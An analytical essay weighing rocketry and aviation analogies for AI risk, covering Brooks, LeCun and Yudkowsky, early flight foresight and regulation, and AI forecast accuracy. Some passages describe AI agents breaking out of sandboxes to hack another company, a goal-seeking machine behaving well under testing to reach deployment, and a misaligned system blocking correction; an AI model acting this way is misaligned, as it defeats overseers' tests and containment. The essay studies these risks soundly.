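The mass in the last column has to include the engines, tanks and crew, and 22 grams is about the weight of an AA battery. Dropping empty tanks on the way up helps engineers get closer to these limits, but not past them. Burning hydrogen with oxygen raises the exhaust speed to roughly 4.5 kilometres per second, which cuts the figure for the largest planet to about 4,300, still far too high for a workable rocket.

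The rocket's mass ratio grows exponentially with the planet's size, so moderate uncertainty about the size makes the mass ratio enormously uncertain. Someone who knew only that the planet was between one and four times Earth's diameter could be wrong about the mass ratio by a factor of 3,000. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have given a convincing argument about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. He is right, but a physicist in 1820 already had half of what was necessary. He could calculate the orbital speed from Newton's mechanics, but could not yet work out the exhaust speed from chemistry. For human-level AI, we don't know how much the task requires or how much our methods can deliver, and a small error in either might change the difficulty enormously.

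This is a good argument against being sure that human-level AI is near. Brooks uses it to be sure that human-level AI is far away, which is a weaker argument because he considers only planets larger than Earth. The table also has a row for a planet with half of Earth's diameter, where a quarter of the launch mass reaches orbit and spaceflight is fairly easy.

 

Suppose a person thinks that half, equal and double are equally likely. The average mass ratio is then about 78, five times Earth's, so it is reasonable to call the expected difficulty high, but there is still a one in three chance that the job is easy. That chance should matter more than the average to someone worried about what might come back from the Moon, though the average should matter more to someone planning a trip there. Brooks writes that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time" and, in the next sentence,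 that we don't know for how long, but the gravity well analogy supports only the second claim.

### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun uses an analogy with aeroplanes to argue about AI safety. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

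In April 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023). Much of it was about corporate law, which LeCun offered as evidence that people can control very capable entities. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense" and cited the East India Company, which acquired armies and took over a large part of the world.

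In a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark that same month, LeCun wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. He expected safety to come from repeated refinement, as it had with cars and aeroplanes, and said that until somebody had a "semi credible design" people were "discussing the sex of angels". At worst, he argued, nobody would find a good way to make the machines safe, so nobody would deploy them.

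LeCun has repeated the comparison with various dates. TechSpot quotes him telling the BBC that it was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when turbojets "were not invented yet". In May 2024, a departing OpenAI researcher wrote that we urgently needed to learn to control machines much cleverer than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reproduces LeCun's reply that first we need a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He added that it was as if someone in 1925 had called for urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

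The choice of year matters more than LeCun seems to think. Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. Someone who asked that year how to make a turbojet safe would have been early, but could already have asked Whittle, and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later. In 1920 the same question would have been much harder to act on. LeCun's argument holds only if AI is at the stage jet engines had reached in 1920, and the comparison cannot show that it is.

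LeCun gives his fullest explanation in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He says Yudkowsky believes that someone will switch on a superintelligent system, get it slightly wrong and immediately lose control of the world. LeCun compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without any testing and hoping it doesn't blow up, which no sensible engineer would do. He also says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. This is a fair criticism of people who only list possible disasters.

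*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into separate premises, helps to show what else LeCun is assuming. Engineers adjusted turbojet designs over decades rather than starting from a general principle of safety, and a better turbojet is a safer one. LeCun likewise expects better AI systems to be more useful and more controllable. He also expects them to come gradually, starting with machines as clever as cats, and engineers to add guardrails as they go. He still held this view in October 2026, when he said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to Park's (2026) Korean news story *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*.

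### Crashes that leave someone to learn from them

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's account of how airliners became safe, saying that the trial and error killed thousands of passengers. In his reply to Tegmark, LeCun granted that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but said that it will not wipe out humanity.

If he is right about that, the analogy works well. People accepted the early crashes because each one killed a limited number of passengers and left wreckage for investigators to study. Rocketry has the same advantage. Mowshowitz's *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (2023) starts from a SpaceX launch in which the rocket blew up before reaching orbit. The launch damaged property but apparently hurt nobody, and SpaceX could try again after repairing the launch pad.

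The early-caution argument is mostly about irreversible loss, meaning harm that cannot be undone or learned from afterwards. Trial and error made airliners safe, but it can be disastrous when a failure is irreversible. Suppose that each trial of a new machine has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, and that engineers need a hundred trials to make it reliable. If a failure is a crash, they should expect about five crashes and will learn something from each. If a failure is an irreversible loss, they must get through all hundred trials without one, and the chance of that is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

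This assumes that every trial could be fatal, which LeCun rejects. He argues that engineers will make their mistakes on machines too weak to do lasting damage, so by the time they build a dangerous one, they will know how to do it safely. That is possible, but it is a claim about AI, not turbojets, and like Brooks's procession of grumpy machines, it depends on the weak machines showing the fault that matters. One commenter on Mowshowitz's transcript thought the most useful question for technical experts to debate was how much warning people would get, and doubted that most people share LeCun's confidence that companies would definitely stop if a system were unsafe.

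### Machines with aims

An aeroplane has no aims of its own, so engineers can treat engine tests as a fair sample of what the engine will do in service. A cracked turbine blade may be hard to find, but the engine isn't deliberately hiding it. Engineers can't be as sure about a machine that pursues goals and can recognize a test. It might behave well in the test because that is the best way to get into service.

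LeCun thinks such fears project human nature onto machines. He told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever but don't want to rule anybody. Mowshowitz's commenters also quote him as writing that machines would have to be "specifically designed" to take over, and that people will obviously design them not to. The orangutan example is a decent answer to anyone who thinks intelligence by itself produces ambition, but it doesn't address harm that requires no ambition, such as the damage done by Wiener's bottle factory.

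An incident in July 2026 is a good test of the turbojet comparison. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that this was "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have kept the agents away from other computers.

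He may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented it, but his explanation fits badly with the claim that a better machine is a safer one. A less capable agent would presumably have stayed inside the same leaky sandbox, because it could not have used the leak. Improving an agent can therefore make an adequate sandbox inadequate. Aviation engineers have never had to design for this problem, because improving a turbojet does not weaken the test stand that holds it.

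### What lies between here and the Moon

A commenter on Brooks's essay liked the analogy but objected that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty. The commenter expected many interesting machines between today's AI and human-level AI, with useful applications and "interesting fragments of minds", and thought that leaving them out encourages a kind of magical thinking in which people create a mind all at once or not at all. A better comparison might be the chemistry of living things. People once believed that making organic molecules required some vital force, but chemists gradually made increasingly complicated ones.

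This seems to me the most damaging objection to the Moon.

A rocket that gets halfway to the Moon has achieved very little, whereas a machine with half of a person's abilities may be worth a lot of money, which pays for the next machine. Progress towards human-level AI therefore doesn't depend on anyone deciding to pursue it. AI also doesn't reach human level at everything at once, so it could become dangerous before it gets there. For example, a system could be very good at breaking into computers while still being very bad at folding laundry.

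But the objection only partly favours early caution. The reader noted that useful intermediate machines could encourage people to build longer ladders as well as parts of the eventual rocket. And if there are many steps on the way, there are more opportunities for the refinement LeCun has in mind than a flight to the Moon would allow.

### Yudkowsky's rocket

Yudkowsky has used rockets to argue for the opposite conclusion. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is set in a world where people have aircraft and plans for spaceplanes but no theory of how things move in space. One character, Beth, works at an institute that clearly stands for MIRI. She worries that if engineers aim a rocket at the place where the Moon appears in the sky, it may not reach the Moon.

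Alfonso, who is friendly but puzzled, keeps mistaking Beth's concern for a more familiar one. He asks if she means that high winds will blow the spaceplane off course, in which case she ought to be testing fins with aeroplane engineers. Beth says fins are important and she is glad somebody is working on them, but they are not her problem. He then asks if she is afraid of ill-intentioned people using spaceplanes, but that is not her concern either. Her institute studies an artificially simple question, how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a planet forever, because nobody in her world can answer even that.

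The fins stand for the ordinary work of making today's AI reliable, and the missing theory of orbits stands for a theory of how to give a very capable machine the goal its makers intend. Yudkowsky argues that improving the fins will never produce the theory. A pilot can correct an aeroplane's course by looking out of the window, but a spacecraft pointed straight at the Moon will miss it, even with more powerful engines.

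Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue is a clever reply to people who think all safety work should look like testing current products, but it is less successful as an argument for urgency. Beth says her problem will probably take the longest to solve. That is a reason to start early if people must solve it before launch, but the dialogue gives little reason to think they must. If a rocket misses the Moon, engineers can build another, though it is expensive. Real lunar missions also correct their course on the way. Yudkowsky can answer that navigators need a theory of orbits to know which correction to make, and that a misaligned superintelligence would not permit corrections. His case depends on the second answer, which does not come from rocketry.

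Yudkowsky's dialogue also benefits from hindsight, since Alfonso looks slow only because readers already know that Newtonian mechanics exists and that Beth is right. Nobody yet knows whether there is a theory of alignment for AI researchers to find.

### Which stage is AI at?

The three writers have taken the same history and put AI in a different place in it.

| Writer | Today's AI | The machine to come | Conclusion |
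|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Early powered aeroplanes | A landing on the Moon | It is far off and needs another invention |
| LeCun | Aviation before the turbojet | A reliable jet airliner | Safety will come with refinement of a real design |
| Yudkowsky | Aircraft without a theory of orbits | A rocket aimed at the Moon | The theory has to come before the launch |

Each analogy shows that something is possible, because it has happened at least once. A technique can improve quickly for decades and still be unable to reach some goal. Engineers can make a frightening machine very safe without having solved the problem in advance. Some tasks require a theory that tinkering with existing machines cannot supply. These possibilities are compatible. For example, AI might need another invention, and that invention might need a theory of alignment before anyone switches it on.

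We can't tell from the analogy with flight where AI is now. An observer in 1910 could have watched aeroplanes climb higher every year, and an observer in 1944 could have watched the German V-2 rocket do the same. Both would have seen rapid progress, but only the second would have been looking at an early version of the machine that went to the Moon 25 years later. Rapid progress is about as likely at either stage, so it barely helps an observer tell which stage they are in. We can distinguish the two stages today only because we know that rockets reached the Moon.

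Somebody in 1910 could have shown without an analogy that aeroplanes would not reach the Moon, because wings need air to push against and there is none on the way. To show that deep learning has a similar limit, Brooks would have to identify something it needs that will run out, and he doesn't do so in his essay. LeCun does propose a limit. He told TIME that language models are an "off-ramp" on the highway to truly intelligent machines, and he said in Seoul that systems which rely on what they have learned do not understand the physical world well enough and would need a new design that can predict what will happen next. People can check this claim about AI. At the same event, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, but he made large exceptions for mathematics and software development.

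## What early flight shows about foresight and precaution

The history of flight is also a useful test case, whatever stage AI has reached. People imagined flying machines long before they could build them, and they left letters, laws and newspaper articles about what they expected. So we can check what they foresaw, how early, and whether it helped them. Some foresaw the broad kinds of harm a century or more ahead, but they could do very little with the knowledge. The dates they predicted were mostly badly wrong. Engineers found most of the remedies only once they had aircraft to study, though the Wright brothers got surprisingly far with kites.

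### Warnings about machines that did not exist

In 1670, the Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi described an airship that would hang from four airless copper spheres. It could not have flown, because spheres thin enough to float would collapse under atmospheric pressure, as the Linda Hall Library explains. Watson's *Three Prophetic Aeronautical Prints* reproduces the passage in which Lana predicted what such a ship could do. It could hover over any town and land soldiers there. Its crew could drop fire on ships, castles and houses from a height that no gun could reach, so "no City can be secure against attack". Lana did not try to build one, since he thought God would never allow an invention that would so disturb civil government.

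Lana was wrong about how the machine would work and wrong about whether anyone would ever fly, but he was right about the harm. His argument needed only one property of the airship, that its owner could put it above anything he wanted to attack. The rest followed from the fact that dropped objects hit what is below them and the assumption that people would be willing to drop them. His example counts against the idea that we can say nothing useful about a technology's dangers until we know how it works. It only partly answers Brooks's story about Newton and the iPhone, because Newton has to guess what the phone can do, whereas Lana assumed that his ship could fly and asked what would follow.

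The first balloons rose in France in 1783, when Benjamin Franklin was there as an American diplomat. American Heritage recounts that he quickly thought of using them to send an engineer up to look at an enemy's army and to carry messages out of a besieged town. In a January 1784 letter, included in Franklin's *Experiments with Balloons, 1783*, he wrote that five thousand balloons with two men in each would cost no more than five warships, and that no prince could afford to station troops everywhere ten thousand men might come down from the clouds. He hoped this might convince sovereigns of "the folly of wars".

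The English writer Horace Walpole had less faith in sovereigns than Franklin did. In a letter of December 1783 (*Letters of Horace Walpole*), he hoped that balloons would prove "only playthings for the learned and the idle" and would not become engines of destruction, as scientific discoveries so often did. He added that if people could reach the Moon, they would think of making it a province of some European kingdom. Walpole admitted that he knew almost nothing about balloons. He reasoned from what people had done with earlier inventions, and this proved a better guide than Franklin's hope about peace.

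| What they foresaw | Who and when | When it happened | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an enemy army from the air | Franklin, 1783 | Maubeuge, 1794 | 11 years |
| Carrying messages out of a besieged city | Franklin, 1783 | Paris, 1870 | 87 years |
| Bombing a city | Lana, 1670 | Venice, 1849 | 179 years |
| Landing large numbers of troops | Lana, 1670, and Franklin, 1784 | Norway and the Netherlands, 1940 | 270 and 156 years |

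The balloon at Maubeuge was tethered by a cable, and the French government had created its first company of military balloonists only two months earlier, according to the École de l'air et de l'espace (2019). At Venice, the besieging Austrians released unmanned balloons carrying bombs, and the wind blew some of them back. Franklin's invasion had to wait until aircraft could be steered, a problem he had passed over. Balloons drift with the wind, so his ten thousand men would have been scattered across the country they were invading, or might have missed it entirely.

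Watson, writing just after the Second World War, claimed that people in the balloon age had seriously suggested, and even tried, almost every use and misuse of aeroplanes. This slightly overstates their foresight, because Watson was picking out prints that had come true. One of his examples, from about 1803, shows the French attacking England with balloons, barges and a tunnel under the Channel. A tunnel now exists, but it has never been used for an invasion. In 1784 Walpole playfully imagined a future in which seaports became deserted villages and the French ploughed up their roads as useless. Nobody has counted all the failed predictions, so we can't say how often the early writers were right, but they did predict the biggest harm, attack from the air.

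It is much harder to say what anyone at the time should have done about Lana's warning. The Royal Society in London heard his chapter in 1679, in what its archive lists as a *Latin translation of Lana's Prodromo Cap 6*, so some of the best scientists in Europe had a clear warning more than a century before the first balloon. But they could not have designed an air-raid shelter against a weapon with no known weight, speed or range, and any treaty they persuaded kings to sign would have lapsed from neglect. In the formula for early work, the loss was large and foreseeable, but the share of it that anyone could prevent in 1679 was close to zero, which is a fair point for the too-early argument.

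### Harms that hardly anyone foresaw

No writer of the balloon age seems to have worried about metal fatigue, hijackers, aircraft carrying diseases between continents, or engine exhaust warming the planet. These harms went unforeseen for different reasons.

Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks in a part under repeated loads, even when each load is harmless on its own. Balloonists had little reason to worry about it, but by the time of the Wrights, railway engineers had known about it for half a century because it broke axles. In 1948 the novelist Nevil Shute, a former aircraft engineer, published a story about an airliner whose tail was going to fail from fatigue, six years before real airliners broke up from it.

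Hijacking requires passengers, or at least a pilot to threaten. Revolutionaries in Peru tried to take over an American pilot's plane in 1931, but the United States did not make airlines screen every passenger until 1973, after more than a hundred attempted hijackings in five years. Although this harm needed no new science, the obvious precaution took four decades and many incidents to arrive.

Health officials did better at anticipating the spread of disease. Governments agreed on a sanitary convention for air travel in 1933, when very few people flew, largely because they feared that aircraft would carry yellow fever to countries that had never had it. Nobody mentioned this harm in 1784, but it was foreseeable well before it became serious, once there were regular air routes and specialists who knew that mosquitoes spread the disease.

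The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth in 1896, seven years before anybody flew an aeroplane. But the first few wooden biplanes burned so little fuel that nobody had a reason to connect flying with warming.

Lana and Franklin asked what somebody could deliberately do with an aircraft. They missed the harms that came from inside the machine or from the large number of machines, which can't be worked out by thinking about what it means to be above a city. Lists of AI's dangers probably have the same fault. An incomplete list may still be right about the dangers it includes, but safeguards against those dangers won't necessarily protect anyone from the ones it leaves out.

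### Forecasts of when people would fly

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American scientists of his time, wrote in 1901 that carrying even one man through the air at will would require some new metal or some new force. He conceded that the twentieth century might discover one. In October 1903, he explained that size was one of the difficulties. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area grows only fourfold. Each square foot of wing must then hold up twice as much weight, which puts bigger machines at a disadvantage.

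This arithmetic is right, and it still troubles aircraft designers. But the lift of a wing is

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is its speed through the air, *C* depends on its shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for the density of the air. The larger machine can make up the shortfall by flying faster, and because speed enters as a square, it needs to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb had found a real law and mistaken it for a barrier, because he held the speed fixed and engineers did not have to. Anyone who proposes a hard limit for a technology, as LeCun does for language models, runs the same risk. The limit may be real, but it may also depend on something that engineers are able to change.

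Newcomb was cautious compared with the *New York Times*. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, the newspaper reasoned that evolution had needed a very long time to give birds wings, and suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew ten weeks later, on 17 December.

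Wilbur Wright's own forecast was also poor. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He said the mistake had made him distrust himself ever since and avoid all predictions. The number may not be exact, since he was telling the story as a joke at a dinner in his honour, seven years after the event. The biography that Orville authorized gives the figure as a thousand years.

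Whatever number of years Wilbur Wright gave, we know why he was gloomy. The brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. One reason was that they had used an old value of 0.005 for the constant *k* (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The correct value is about 0.0033, so this error alone made their calculated lift about 50% too high. Differences in wing shape explained much of the rest. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured around 200 model wings, and found out what was wrong. "Fifty years" was an honest report of how hard the problem seemed to Wilbur when he was using the wrong value in his equations.

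In 1901, the novelist H. G. Wells predicted that a successful aeroplane would fly long before the year 2000 and "very probably before 1950", and that armies would use it as soon as it flew. Zenko (2011), in *Airpower Turns 100*, says his date was off by four decades. This is a bit harsh, since the first flight, in 1903, came before 1950. Wells gave a wide range of dates, which was all the evidence supported, but he was confident about military use, which began within eight years of the first flight.

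Some people also expected flight much too soon. In 1843, the English inventor William Henson tried to raise money for an airline that would take passengers to India and China in a steam-powered aeroplane. He could not get even a large model to fly properly. Even a forecast that powered flight was fifty years away would have been a decade too early, because the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903.

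### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The Wrights' story is famous in the debate about AI largely because of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay cites Wilbur's fifty years and adds that some esteemed intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had done it. (Newcomb and the *New York Times* are not in the essay, though people often tell these stories together.)

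The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting their time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all walk out without embarrassment.

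Yudkowsky argues that human-level AI will have no such alarm. Every impressive result will be ambiguous, like smoke under a door, because somebody respectable will always be able to say it only shows that the task was easier than people thought. People who say it is too early to work on alignment are in effect planning to start when a signal comes, and if none ever comes, they will never start.

Early flight supports one step of this argument, the claim that the people closest to a breakthrough often can't tell that it is close. "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. If Wilbur Wright couldn't tell, someone with only average knowledge of the field couldn't have either. Yudkowsky tested this on a panel of well-known AI researchers who had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that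 they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

This is a good argument against trusting a confident "not soon", but it does not show that such statements are usually wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was. To learn how often they were wrong, somebody would have to collect all the forecasts, including the correct ones made by people who declined to invest in Henson's airline.

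The Wrights' first powered flight also came with more warning than the anecdote suggests. By the autumn of 1902 they had a glider that they could steer reliably. The engineer Octave Chanute, who had watched them at Kitty Hawk, described their gliders to French enthusiasts the following spring. Anyone listening to Chanute would have had most of a year's notice, but they would have needed to know to listen to him even though Langley had government money and a much more powerful engine.

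A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that people leave a building when an alarm rings because schools have drilled them since childhood, and they might learn to respond to an agreed sign of AI progress in the same way. Even an arbitrary sign might work if people had practised. Yudkowsky's argument shows that no alarm will go off by itself, but it is less clear that people can't create one.

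### Police orders and peace conferences

Officials began regulating aircraft almost as soon as they flew. In August 1783, an unmanned balloon from Paris came down in the village of Gonesse, where the inhabitants attacked it with scythes and pitchforks and dragged the remains through the fields behind a horse (Cabinet, 2003). The government issued a notice assuring people that such machines could not possibly cause any harm. Lenoir, the head of the Paris police, was one of the officials who signed it, and the following April he banned balloon flights without a special permit.

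*An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, identifies this order of 23 April 1784 as the first air law. Ypres, Namur and Hamburg soon had similar rules. The order was meant mainly to prevent fires, since many balloons of the day carried burning straw or a spirit lamp over thatched roofs and dry crops. It was a modest precaution against a hazard that people could already see, and it probably prevented some fires, though nobody kept figures. But according to Photo12's *Miolan and Janinet's experiment on 11th July 1784*, a hot-air balloon went up in flames in the Luxembourg gardens that July before it had left the ground, and the paying spectators rushed in and destroyed the remains.

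Angry crowds were one of the main dangers of early ballooning. Franklin mentioned a crowd in Bordeaux that pulled down a man's house and nearly killed him after he took their money and failed to get his balloon off the ground. In 1822, a New York court held a balloonist liable for the damage onlookers did when he was forced to land on someone's property. Lawyers dealt with this sort of harm as it came up, using the ordinary law of trespass, and nobody needed to have foreseen it.

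A town can also legislate too early. In 1908, Kissimmee, Florida, passed an ordinance regulating its airspace. Air & Space's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes* points out that the town had no aircraft. The ordinance banned flying machines from passing within ten feet of a street and required those within twenty feet of the pavement to stay below eight miles per hour. Offenders faced up to ninety days in the town jail. The ordinance also recommended that the council buy an aeroplane to enforce it. The councillors had imagined aircraft as cars in the air, and an aeroplane that obeyed their speed limit would have been too slow to stay up, though the mistake did little harm.

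The Hague declaration of 1899 was a much more serious attempt. Delegates to a peace conference there agreed to prohibit dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, or "by other new methods of a similar nature". They recognised the danger four years before the first aeroplane flight and twelve years before anyone bombed troops from an aeroplane. But the ban lasted only five years. The American delegate William Crozier proposed the limit because he expected the technology to improve, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration*. Under the text published by the ICRC as *Declaration (IV,1)*, the ban also applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it, and it lapsed if any other country joined in.

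The ban ran out in September 1905. Russia and Japan fought a war during its last two years without bombing each other from the air, but this is little evidence that the ban worked, because neither had an aircraft that was much good for bombing. By the second Hague conference in 1907, steerable airships existed, and the great powers had become less willing to give them up. The conference produced a new declaration, to run until the end of a third conference, although Sand and colleagues write that it did not renew the old one. According to the Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907), Britain, the United States, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Bolivia ratified the new declaration, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia never signed it.

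On 1 November 1911, during Italy's invasion of what is now Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew over an Ottoman camp and dropped four grenades of about five pounds each. Most exploded in open desert, but others hit people who were not fighting. The Ottoman government protested, citing the 1907 declaration. The Italians replied that it mentioned only balloons, according to Afterburner's *112 years since the first bomb dropping from an aircraft*. That was a poor reading, since the text also referred to "new methods", but the declaration didn't bind Italy, which had not signed it. The Ottomans had signed but never ratified it.

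Because the third conference never met, the declaration of 1907 is still formally in force, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, and bombers killed hundreds of thousands of people in the Second. The diplomats had foreseen the danger well. Governments readily agreed to ban aerial bombing while it was useless, but most of the powerful ones lost interest as soon as it began to look useful, and the five-year limit gave them an opportunity to change their minds.

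Other early rule-making was more useful. Sand and colleagues think that lawyers were able to foresee and settle many of the legal problems of flight before aircraft made them urgent. In 1910, France invited the European powers to a conference on air navigation, partly because at least ten German balloons had crossed the border in 1908 with more than 25 aviators aboard, most of them army officers. Nineteen states drafted 55 articles on matters such as registration, rules of the road and prohibited zones. The conference ended without a treaty, for political reasons. But when governments wanted one in 1919, several of the draft's main principles were ready to use, and these also influenced the Chicago convention of 1944. The draft may have been the most useful early precaution that anyone took about flight. It dealt with how states would share the air, where they all had something to gain from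 a rule, whereas the Hague ban required them to give up a weapon.

### How flying became safe

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glider flights, steering by swinging his body from side to side. In August 1896 he lost control, fell and broke his neck. News of the accident helped persuade the Wrights to take up the problem of flight and to focus on control. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* explains that they put control before the engine because a pilot with full control could glide slowly to the ground if the engine died, instead of falling to his death.

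The Wright brothers spent years on gliders before they added a motor. They often flew the gliders from the ground like kites, so that a crash would not hurt anyone. When they flew in them, they stayed low and over soft sand. They twisted the wings to keep the machine level, added a movable tail, and learned about tail spins from accidents. The theory of the day was little help and some of it was wrong, so they needed a wind tunnel. They added a motor only once they could steer, and it produced only about 12 horsepower. Langley had worked on power before control. His engine produced about 52 horsepower, which was remarkable in 1903, but his machine crashed into the Potomac twice.

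This is an encouraging story for people who want to work on AI safety early. The Wrights did much of their safety work before there was an aeroplane, by finding cheap and harmless things that behaved enough like one. This didn't slow them down, because control was what everyone else lacked. But it matters that the brothers were risking their own lives and that the danger was obvious. The Roots of Progress contrasts them with the first X-ray technicians, who tested their machines on their bare hands because they didn't know the rays were harmful. Many later had their hands amputated. The same article does not claim that the Wrights' method would carry over directly to AI.

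The method also did not make flying safe. In September 1908, Orville was demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army when a propeller split and caught a wire that braced the tail. The crash badly injured him and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, who became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. The brothers' kite tests could not have revealed this danger, because kites have no propellers.

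For the next 18 years, almost anybody in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and investigating accidents. Much of the pressure for the law came from the industry, which had noticed that fear of flying was keeping customers away. It would have been hard to write such a law in 1903, because an inspector has to know what tends to break before certifying an aircraft.

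The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had been carrying passengers for less than two years when one broke up in the air near the island of Elba in January 1954, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets. Inspectors didn't know what had caused the crash, so engineers made some fifty changes to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

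The Royal Navy recovered much of the Elba wreck from the seabed. Meanwhile, investigators at Farnborough put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because of a crack that had grown from the corner of a window. The makers had foreseen the danger of fatigue and tested for it before the Comet entered service, and their test section had survived 18,000 cycles. But the result was misleading, because they had earlier put the same section under twice the normal pressure to check its strength, and this had accidentally toughened the metal where a crack would start.

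The two kinds of knowledge therefore arrived at very different times. Lana could see in 1670 that aircraft would put cities at risk, because he only had to think about what people would do from the air. To save the passengers on a Comet, engineers had to know how that aircraft's aluminium skin behaved around its windows, and the only way to find out was to build the aeroplane. The Wrights are a partial exception, and so are the lawyers of 1910, whose rules did not depend on what an aircraft was made of.

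In 1929, US airlines had roughly one fatal crash for every million miles they flew. In 2024, the world's airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights. If the average flight is around a thousand miles, that is about one for every six billion miles. Most of the gain came from people who studied wreckage, changed something and flew again. Safety kept improving long after the pioneers. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell by a factor of nearly 40 between the 1970s and around 2020.

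## How reliable forecasts of machine intelligence have been

Wilbur Wright predicted that human flight was fifty years away and learned within about two years that he was wrong. People who forecast when human-level AI will arrive usually have to wait decades to learn whether they were right, and some don't live long enough to find out.

### The study Brooks cites

Brooks argued in a 2014 Robohub essay that everyone was guessing. His evidence came from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance.

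The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The one clear pattern was that people tended to predict dates about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these looked much like the rest. Experts seemed to be doing no better than journalists and amateurs.

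Armstrong and Sotala also had a general reason to expect bad forecasts. People get good at predicting things when they can repeat the task and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters can. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes only a few forecasts in a career about a kind of machine that has never existed.

The reliability of a forecast also depends on whether the remaining work is "grind" or "insight". Project managers can estimate grind tolerably well, but nobody knows how to estimate when someone will have an idea. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, whose age suggested that it probably wasn't about to be solved. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. That was fourteen years later, so a solution had not been imminent, but few mathematicians in 2012 would have predicted the date, which illustrates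 the paper's point that insight is hard to forecast.

### A misread spreadsheet

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. One of its eight columns for how forecasters had arrived at their dates was "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who offered an intuition without further argument and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Armstrong and Sotala had treated this column as a list of experts, so an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Brooks all appeared in both groups, which makes it less surprising that the groups agreed. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were free to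 download.

Armstrong then counted again, this time by the forecaster's field. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
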